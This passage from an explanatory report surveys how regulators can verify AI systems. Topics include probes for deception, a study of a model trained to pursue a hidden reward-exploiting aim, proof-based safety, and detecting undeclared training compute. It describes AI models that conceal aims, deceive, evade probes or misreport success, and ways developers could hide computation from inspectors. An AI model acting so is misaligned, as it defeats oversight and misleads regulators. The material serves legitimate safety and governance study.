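| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behavioural tests and documents | Partly, with special access |
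| California's SB-53 | Behavioural tests and documents | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 | Documents and some access to the model's internals | No |

SB-53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks. According to Seth and Sankarapu, such a report is meaningful only if developers can show, for example, that a model has no tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control. Singapore's approach is better because its toolkit mostly covers properties that a test can measure.

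Seth and Sankarapu's rating for California doesn't quite fit their definition of the gap. The law accepts test results and documents, which developers can readily supply, but it gets a poor rating because claims about catastrophic risk would need stronger evidence. So the comparison is more persuasive as a list of laws that require too little evidence for their claims than as a measure of missing access. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also concede that some of the gap may be deliberate, since regulators in many fields ask for a documented procedure because nobody can verify the outcome.

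### Looking inside the model

An aim that a model conceals in its answers may still be detectable in its internal calculations. In a 2025 experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the automated scoring system used in its training, even where the scoring was mistaken. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

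Seth and Sankarapu cite this as evidence for studying models' internals. It only partly supports them, because the successful teams could also search the training data, and a comparison of four teams can't separate the effects of the two advantages. The insurer's regulator may therefore want to ask for access to both the model's internals and its training data.

Another method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it writes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deception, then tested them on scenarios in which a model concealed something, such as insider trading. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive reply higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. Guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probes caught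 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

If a test for hidden aims had error rates that low, it would be far more useful than the behavioural test above. A clean result would reduce a 10% probability of a hidden aim to (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90), or about 0.6%. But the probes detect deception in the reply that the model is writing. A model whose hidden aim affects only rare cases may write thousands of sincere replies, and a probe would correctly find no deception in them.

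False alarms matter too when lies are rare. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 10,000 refusal letters are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9 or 10 deceptive letters and about 100 honest ones. Someone could reasonably read about 110 letters instead of 10,000, but a flag alone wouldn't prove that a letter was deceptive.

Researchers also know the right answer in these experiments because they created the deception or planted the aim themselves. An aim that arises by accident may leave different traces. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, thinks testers can usually find planted aims that the model is aware of, but warns that today's models may be an easy case. A developer might also train a model, deliberately or not, so that a probe of its internals detects no problem even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

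Seth and Sankarapu take this last objection seriously. They propose voluntary trials that combine three kinds of evidence:

- A probe predicts from the model's internals whether a property, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, applies to a given prompt.
- Researchers alter parts of the calculation to find out which of them the behaviour depends on.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows when the internal pattern appeared.

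An outside verifier would repeat all three tests inside secure hardware and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller versions of the second test feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet the full set of tests for models with more than 400 billion. The trials would also leave their central question open, because a verifier must be able to decide each claim from a set of examples. That is possible for a claim that the model reliably refuses certain requests, but not for the claim that it has no hidden aim.

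Outside researchers have gained more access than the 2024–25 agreements gave them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who may receive unreleased versions of models, training data and monitoring records. One of them, Goodfire, will study the models' internals. Another, Apollo, will investigate whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

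### Where behavioural tests are enough

Defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators rarely need certainty. In aviation and medicine, regulators accept evidence that serious failures are unlikely. They argue that AI developers can provide similar evidence by combining good tests with a documented safety argument. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for claims about bias, robustness to specified inputs and narrow capabilities. They doubt that it extends to hidden aims, because physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a medical device can fail, and nobody has a similar account of how advanced AI can fail.

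The insurer can turn much of what patients mean by honesty into a narrower claim, such as that fewer than one in 1,000 of its refusal letters misstates the policy. To check this, the regulator would pick letters at random after the insurer had sent them and have lawyers compare each one with the policy. If they found no misstatement in 6,623 letters, the regulator could be 99% confident that the true rate was below 0.07%. This would hold whatever the model's aims and whether or not it had treated any letter as a test.

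A rate of 0.07% still allows almost 700 false letters in every million. If a hidden aim caused them, they might all concern the same expensive drug. The regulator could sample letters about that drug separately, but it would first have to suspect a problem with them.

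## Can a mathematical proof guarantee a safe outcome?

A random sample of the insurer's letters may miss a few hundred false ones about a single drug, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible case. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before anyone uses them. Such a proof requires an exact definition of "safe" and an exact description of the world in which the system will act.

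### Two proposals

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI, because even a superintelligent system can't prove something false. A proof may be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and one checker they cite is only 300 lines long. They want software to carry a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and they want computer chips that won't run software without one. Drones and machines that make DNA would also require proofs. AI would write most of the code and proofs, while people would keep control of the specifications, with AI's help.

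*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) describes a broader family of methods. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

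Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They think AI needs a similar change, because tests can miss serious faults and people will use AI in situations no tester foresaw.

### What the proof takes as given

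The AI's policy *π* gives the probability of each action it might take next, based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model *m* gives the probabilities of what could follow from each action. Where the designers don't know a probability, *m* can contain a set of possibilities, and the proof must hold for all of them. The specification *ψ* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. Let *ψ*(*π*, *m*) be the highest probability of harm that *m* allows when the system follows *π*. The verifier then has to prove that

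*ψ*(*π*, *m*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

| Term | For the insurer | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *π* | How the model decides requests | Examined, on the assumption that the insurer really uses this model |
| *m* | Which requests arrive, and what happens to patients afterwards | Taken as given |
| *ψ* | What counts as harm to a patient | Taken as given |
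| *ε* | How much risk the regulator accepts | Taken as given |

The insurer needs a world model because harm happens outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without one, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *η* at each of *n* steps. A proof that the AI meets its specification in the model then justifies believing that it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − *η*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *η* is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% for 10,000 insurance decisions but only 37% for a million.

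### A correct proof about postcodes

Suppose the regulator worries that the insurer treats patients from poorer districts unfairly. The insurer responds with a proof that its model *h* never uses a patient's postcode. If *x* is everything else in the request, the proof shows that

*h*(*x*, *p*) = *h*(*x*, *p*′) for every *x* and every pair of postcodes *p* and *p*′.

The insurer can make this true by deleting the postcode before the model sees the file. But the file still names the hospital. Imagine two districts, North and South, whose patients are equally entitled to treatment. In the North, 90% of patients use hospital A and 10% use hospital B. In the South, it is the other way round. The model approves 90% of requests from A and 50% from B, whichever district the patient lives in. The approval rates are then

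- North: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%
- South: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%.

The proof is correct, but approval rates for the North and South still differ by 32 percentage points. A model that read the postcode and approved 90% of requests from the North and 50% from the South would have a gap of 40 points, so deleting the postcode removed only a fifth of the gap.

The regulator could ask the insurer to delete the hospital's name too, but the doctor, the pharmacy or the distance travelled might also reveal the district. The hospital could also matter for a good medical reason, for example if only one hospital has a specialist unit. It would be better to specify the result directly, by requiring that approval rates among patients entitled to treatment differ by no more than 2 percentage points between the two districts.

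To prove this, the insurer needs a world model of which patients use which hospital. If that model wrongly assumes that patients in both districts use the hospitals equally, the calculated approval rate is 70% in each, and the insurer has a valid proof that the gap is zero. The regulator should therefore get the figures on hospital use from the hospitals and compare actual decisions by district. The insurer would have to keep patients' postcodes for that comparison, even though its approval model doesn't use them.

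Harm is harder to specify than an approval rate. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a chosen default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Under this definition, wrongly refusing treatment to one of the insurer's patients is harmful if the default is the treatment their policy covers, but not if the default is no treatment. The verifier could prove a limit on harm with either default, so a person has to choose which one to use.

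### Can a world model be reliable enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis attributing about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

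Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. An engineer may be unable to predict a machine's exact temperature but still know that it will stay below 50 degrees. A proof based on a model is still reliable if the model allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for some things that couldn't. She says this also answers Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting state of something as complex as a human brain in enough detail.

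This caution can lead a regulator to reject a system that meets its standard. Suppose 4% of the insurer's refusals are wrong, and three quarters of the patients affected appeal and win in time, so only 1% of refusals end in harm. If nobody can predict who will appeal, a cautious model must include the case where no one does, and the proven limit on harm is then 4%. A regulator that accepts at most 2% would reject the system, even though the actual rate is 1%.

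Engineers already write adequate world models by hand for some aircraft controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. One commenter on Ammann's post dismissed the idea that anyone could build a useful one for a complex setting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models for AI in more open settings as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn their own world models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the model's error. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe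 decisions.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines shouldn't operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replied that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one simplified cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

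Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark expected a biosafety board, not a program, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would approve a list, and the machine would provably make only the sequences on it. This is much more feasible, but it would prove only that the machine follows the list, and the board would still have to get the list right. Ammann suggests a more ambitious check that compares every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, to rule out infection. She accepts that this is beyond current capabilities and would also block some helpful gene therapies.

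Dickson also accuses the defenders of promising that AI systems will never fail. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that Dalrymple and colleagues only require a measurable limit on the risk. He is right about their definition, which allows *ε* to be greater than zero. Dickson's criticism fits the 2023 proposal better, since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about making violations physically impossible.

### Who writes the specification?

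Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part design only shifts the problem, because the developer now has to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them openly so that regulators and the public can challenge them. That is an advantage if the regulator can check those assumptions. The regulator could compare the insurer's figures on hospital use with the hospitals' own records, but would struggle to check a detailed model of how patients react to bad news.

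Some properties may be impossible to define. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a specification against misinformation can't simply forbid false content. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended. She thinks it better suits power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. Another commenter on her post asked how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. The insurer could therefore prove that its software never misses an appeal deadline, but probably not that its letters never mislead a patient.

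### Neural networks and the machines that run them

According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Tools can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he thinks the results would then be irrelevant to the real model.

The defenders mostly agree, and propose to verify something simpler. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified programs generally won't be neural networks, although neural networks may help to write them. Alternatively, a small verified program can check a neural network's outputs. Suppose a policy covers 20 physiotherapy sessions a year. The insurer's model could refuse a 21st session and cite the rule and the patient's record, and a simple program could confirm that the rule applies before the refusal takes effect. No such program can confirm that a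 treatment is medically unnecessary, because that takes a doctor's judgement. Hatfield-Dodds expects that simple programs won't be able to check many tasks, since ordinary software is unlikely to match machine learning where machine learning is strongest.

Dickson also points out that a customer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect, or someone may have secretly changed its circuits. Ammann suggests combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. For software, the insurer's commitment and proofs of inference can show that the software being run is the software described in the proof. For hardware, the regulator would still have to worry that a company could tamper with its own machines, because it has physical access to them.

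Ammann also wants operators to monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler, safer one if events depart from the world model. This makes sense even if the guarantee is real, because the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. If the insurer's proof assumes that new drugs account for at most 5% of requests, the insurer could send those requests to its staff as soon as the share rises above that. The commenter who doubted Ammann's world models also called monitoring a good idea, but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless.

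### Impossibility results

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

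In its simplest form, their argument concerns an AI system *A* that judges whether computer programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program *G* that runs *A* on *G* itself. *G* runs forever if *A* answers that *G* stops, and otherwise stops at once. If *A* is safe, it can't answer that *G* stops, because *G* would then run forever and the answer would be false. So *G* stops, and anyone who trusts *A* can prove this by the same reasoning. A human has then solved a problem that *A* can't, which means *A* isn't an AGI.

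The proof is valid, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that it may not apply under looser, practical definitions. A system that fails only on specially constructed puzzles could still be extremely capable. The insurer's verifier can also reject any system it can't analyse, so it doesn't have to judge every conceivable program. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, likewise argues that "complete control", which she defines as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a limit on the probability of harm, so they don't need to predict everything the AI will do.

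### What goes wrong in verified software

Ordinary software offers better evidence of how proofs fail in practice. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools and the places where verified code met unverified code.

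*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a newer case in which AI agents did almost all the work. Software verifiers often rely on solvers, large programs that search for a counterexample. If a solver finds one, anyone can check it, but a report that none exists gives them nothing to check. Philipp had AI agents build small checkers that accept such a report only if it comes with a valid proof. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 87,000 lines of code for the main checkers and 45,000 lines of definitions and proofs. People reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs.

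The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers in the main evaluation, which covered the project's own example programs and the checkers themselves. The work also exposed errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One solver ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem than the one it was given.

Philipp still concludes that "Specifications are the remaining risk". One formal description, used to confirm that the solver was solving the right problem, failed four of its six independent reviews, although the agents' own tool had reported complete success every time. Even a published industry standard had a misplaced parenthesis in a definition. Philipp's system prevents agents from weakening a specification after people have approved it, but people can approve a wrong one. The agents that help with the reviews also come almost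 entirely from one model family, so they may share misunderstandings.

Philipp then planted defects to test the whole system. The verified checkers rejected every forged proof, but the ordinary software and procedures that supervised the agents had six gaps. One gap allowed a program to report that it had accepted a proof it had rejected. After repairs, the system stopped all the planted defects, though Philipp warns that it might not stop new variants.

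A specification can also be true but incomplete. One of Philipp's specifications requires that every proof the checker accepts be valid, so a checker that secretly rejected some valid proofs would still meet it. The insurer could similarly prove that its model never approves a treatment outside the policy, but a model that refused every request would also satisfy that specification. The regulator would need a second specification requiring the model to approve treatments the policy covers.

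### What better AI provers change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing verified code and proving it correct the two hard steps. Verifying even a small operating-system kernel had taken people enormous effort. AI can now do much of both, as Philipp's agents show. It also helped Levent Alpöge produce his machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Certifying the solver answers in Philipp's evaluation took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification. The effort of proving code correct is therefore a much weaker objection to verifying ordinary software than it was when Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds made their criticisms. But Philipp verified conventional programs, so the work doesn't resolve Hatfield-Dodds's point about neural networks.

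Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he doubted that it would soon help much with world models and specifications. Success at theorem proving is only weak evidence that it will. A prover can work entirely with symbols, but someone building a world model has to find out which hospitals patients use or how a virus behaves.

AI may still help people notice mistakes in a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two proposed specifications give different results. For example, it could show the regulator two patients who count as equal under one fairness rule but not under another. The regulator would still have to decide which rule is right.

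### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach through a programme that Dalrymple launched. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's original budget as £59 million. ARIA planned to develop a shared language for world models and specifications, tools for checking proofs, and specialised AI systems that would use them.

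In November 2025 ARIA changed course because general AI models were improving so quickly. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that ARIA decided to build a wider set of tools for mathematical assurance instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed those systems, and the programme now aims to demonstrate the tools' value in cybersecurity. Ammann is now programme director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

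Dalrymple has become less hopeful about a full solution. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the Guardian that economic pressure made it unlikely that scientists would learn to make advanced AI reliable in time, and that the next best option was to control and limit the damage. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because some of its specifications are unusually clear. Tegmark and Omohundro note, for example, that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

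## Can outsiders detect computing that a developer does not declare?

The insurer's regulator can compare the proofs with the hospitals' count of requests to find decisions that lack a proof. Nobody keeps a similar count of a developer's computing, so inspectors need other ways to find work that the developer does not declare.

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the checks on an AI treaty into these two kinds. Inspectors test correctness by asking whether the developer did the work it declared and whether that work obeyed the rules. They test completeness by looking for undeclared work on machines they know about, and for machines they don't know about. A cheat needs only one of these four checks to fail. If inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data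 centres, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for their computing use. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

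### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments don't divert material to weapons. Until the 1990s its inspectors concentrated on material that governments had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA already inspected regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, so that the IAEA can look for undeclared work as well as count declared material.

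*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adapting several IAEA practices to data centres, including tamper-evident cameras and visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms. It also notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Inspectors of computing would face a further difficulty because a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, whereas weapons-grade uranium differs physically from ordinary reactor fuel.

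### What each kind of evidence can catch

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from the view that every verification tool is imperfect, so inspectors will often need several that make up for one another's weaknesses. The main candidates differ mostly in what they miss:

| Evidence | What it can catch that the others may miss | What it leaves open |
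|---|---|---|
| Chip records, from factory to disposal | Chips that never arrived at a declared site | What the chips at declared sites compute |
| Site inspection | Hidden rooms, extra machines and tampering with meters | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Network measurement | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Work whose traffic doesn't pass the measuring point |
| Power measurement | Chips that are busy when they should be idle | Smaller amounts of extra work |
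| Re-execution | A false account of a declared computation | Any computation the developer left out |
| Human sources | Plans, hidden sites and collusion to defeat the other checks | Violations known only to a few loyal people |

Re-execution and power measurement work well together. Inspectors can repeat some of the declared work to confirm that it happened and estimate how much electricity it should have used, then measure whether the site used more.

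Security features inside the AI chips could in principle give the most detailed record, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that the developer owns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion. Network taps and power sensors are separate devices that inspectors could add to existing data centres, although the most thorough taps would require changes to the equipment around the chips.

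Human sources can reveal undeclared computing without new technology. Published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know about a violation, which would make a report less likely.

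Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their conclusion is more robust because they assume difficult conditions, in which algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. One of their schemes needs special measuring devices in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to analyse the results without leaking secrets. Ansari is less optimistic about timing. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari reviews, the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. An operation counter built into each chip, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

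### How much computation can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses some electricity, and inspectors can put a meter on the supply cable without relying on the developer's hardware. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy is a poor guide to the number of operations. The energy a machine uses is

*E* = *rC* + *E*<sub>0</sub>,

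where *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the average energy per operation, and *E*<sub>0</sub> covers everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The meter shows only *E*. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, *r* ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the calculation. Even after inspectors have confirmed the number format of the declared work, *r* can vary by a factor of two. Inspectors must therefore accept a fairly high reading as possibly honest, and the margin leaves room for hidden work.

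Kimpson and colleagues express that room as a fraction *β* of the machine's capacity:

*β* = (most hidden operations the readings can't exclude) / (most operations the machine could perform in the period).

The researchers ran an honest and a dishonest workload that used the same total energy, although the dishonest one included hidden operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. *β* is therefore at least 0.41 for inspectors who know only the energy and the declared number format. They also calculated an upper limit of 1.16 for *β*. The limit can exceed 1 because the chip performs some operations faster than the kind used to measure its capacity.

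Consider a cluster that could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations during the period under inspection, ten times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The demonstrated 0.41 would correspond to 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations, about four times the threshold. Further information lowers the upper limit:

| What inspectors know or assume, cumulatively | Upper limit on *β* | Hidden operations |
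|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.16 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| They re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions | 0.34 | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 | 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| The chips' background power stays within the range for active machines | 0.059 | 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

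Only the last two rows are below the EU threshold, and both depend on assumptions about the developer's behaviour. The second row already requires inspectors to observe the chips' clock speed, and no deployable method lets them do this if the developer does not cooperate. Without that observation, re-running the work barely helps, and the limit stays at about 1. Hidden work can also add up across periods. At a limit of 0.059, two periods would allow 1.18 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the threshold.

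However, 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations wouldn't necessarily produce a useful model. The experiment hid simple integer arithmetic, while the EU counts the floating-point operations that developers normally use for training. If the hidden work had to use a format suitable for training, the first upper limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. All the measurements come from single A100 cards. Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole data centre, so the figures for the cluster are extrapolated.

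### Recognising the rhythm of training

The pattern of power use over time can reveal more than the total. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so their power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter outside the developer's control could detect this cycle at a site declared to be running only inference.

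The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping sections and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each section. An algorithm then chooses one frequency per section to get the highest total score, after subtracting a penalty for every jump in frequency, and raises an alarm if that score is high enough.

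In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. The rhythm must also reach the meter through the electrical supply.

The researchers then simulated eight kinds of concealment. Only one seriously weakened the method, and its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. But a test that combined scores from multiple periods caught 87% of these runs within a day. The test was designed to raise a false alarm for at most one in 1,000 honest sites, and did so for three of 2,000 simulated ones. Waiting longer would not have helped with most of the runs it missed, because their scores didn't build up over time.

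Concealment also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a small language model of 30 million weights, the strongest form of concealment required 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Nobody has measured how much extra computation concealment would require for a model of the size that regulators worry about.

All the data-centre readings were synthetic. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the simulated inference themselves and haven't compared it with readings from a real site. The method also detects a regular rhythm, whatever the cause. Large batches of inference can produce a similar pattern, so an alarm is a reason to inspect a site but doesn't prove a violation. If the developer has declared some training there, inspectors already expect the rhythm and need to know how much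 training took place, which total energy use indicates only weakly.

### Fingerprinting what leaves the building

A hidden training run is of little use to a developer who can't get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre by cable. The developer keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random. The developer must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks whether it produces the same output.

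By standard sampling arithmetic, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreported one record in 1,000. The device also rewrites the parts of each message that could carry secret information, and evens out the timing of messages. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, because optical splitters let the developer see every fingerprint sent to the inspectors.

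This would address completeness at a known site more directly than a power meter does, because an output that matches no declared computation would stand out. It wouldn't stop the hidden computation, and people could still carry results out of the building unless inspectors also guarded the doors. Repeating AI computations exactly is also difficult, and the proposal leaves that problem to other work. So far Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their proposal does not cover undeclared data centres.

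### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think verification is most likely to fail at finding hidden sites. Inspectors could track new chips fairly easily, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors and only three make the fast memory they need. Older chips are harder to find. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

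Satellites can find most data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one analysis, an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 chips escaping notice. Their estimate relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

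A site too small for satellites to identify could cross the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a year. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and 1,000 chips would take less than ten months.

### Training spread across many sites

A developer might not need a single large site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled training on many small clusters linked by ordinary internet connections. Each cluster was no more powerful than 16 H100s, the registration threshold in the strictest treaty proposal. Rahman estimates that $31 million of hardware could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations within two years, at about three times the cost of using one data centre. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in California's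 SB-53, would take $3.8 billion.

The resulting models would be worse than those operation counts suggest. Rahman calculates that the 10<sup>25</sup> run would produce a model about as good as an efficient run of 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in one place. For the 10<sup>26</sup> run, the equivalent is only 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The larger estimate is much less certain. The biggest published run using this family of methods performed 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the two estimates extrapolate from it by factors of about 20 and 200.

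Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic or limiting connection speeds. Chip tracking should work better, because spreading out the training wastes computation and so requires more chips. Whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would also help, as would a registration rule that counted a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

Chip tracking works better against large runs than small ones. Rahman's 10<sup>26</sup> example uses about 75,000 chips at more than 4,700 sites. That is 7.5% of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, and many people would have to help install and maintain them. The 10<sup>25</sup> example uses about 540 chips at 34 sites. A registry could be 99.9% complete and still miss all of them, and a few dozen people might be enough to run them.

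## How can a company comply on paper and miss the rule's purpose?

Formal compliance means meeting the letter of a rule without achieving its purpose, so a rule can fail even when everyone obeys it. For example, the insurer's staff spend one minute on each review, which satisfies a law that requires a review of every refusal. Even a complete and accurate declaration doesn't rule out this kind of failure, because it shows only what a company did.

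### Why regulators ask for procedures

A regulator can tell companies which equipment to use, set a target they must meet, or make them plan how to control a risk. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named the planning approach and worked out when it makes sense. Equipment rules suit industries where companies are similar and technology changes slowly. Targets suit problems that inspectors can measure cheaply. If companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, the regulator may have little choice but to regulate how companies plan.

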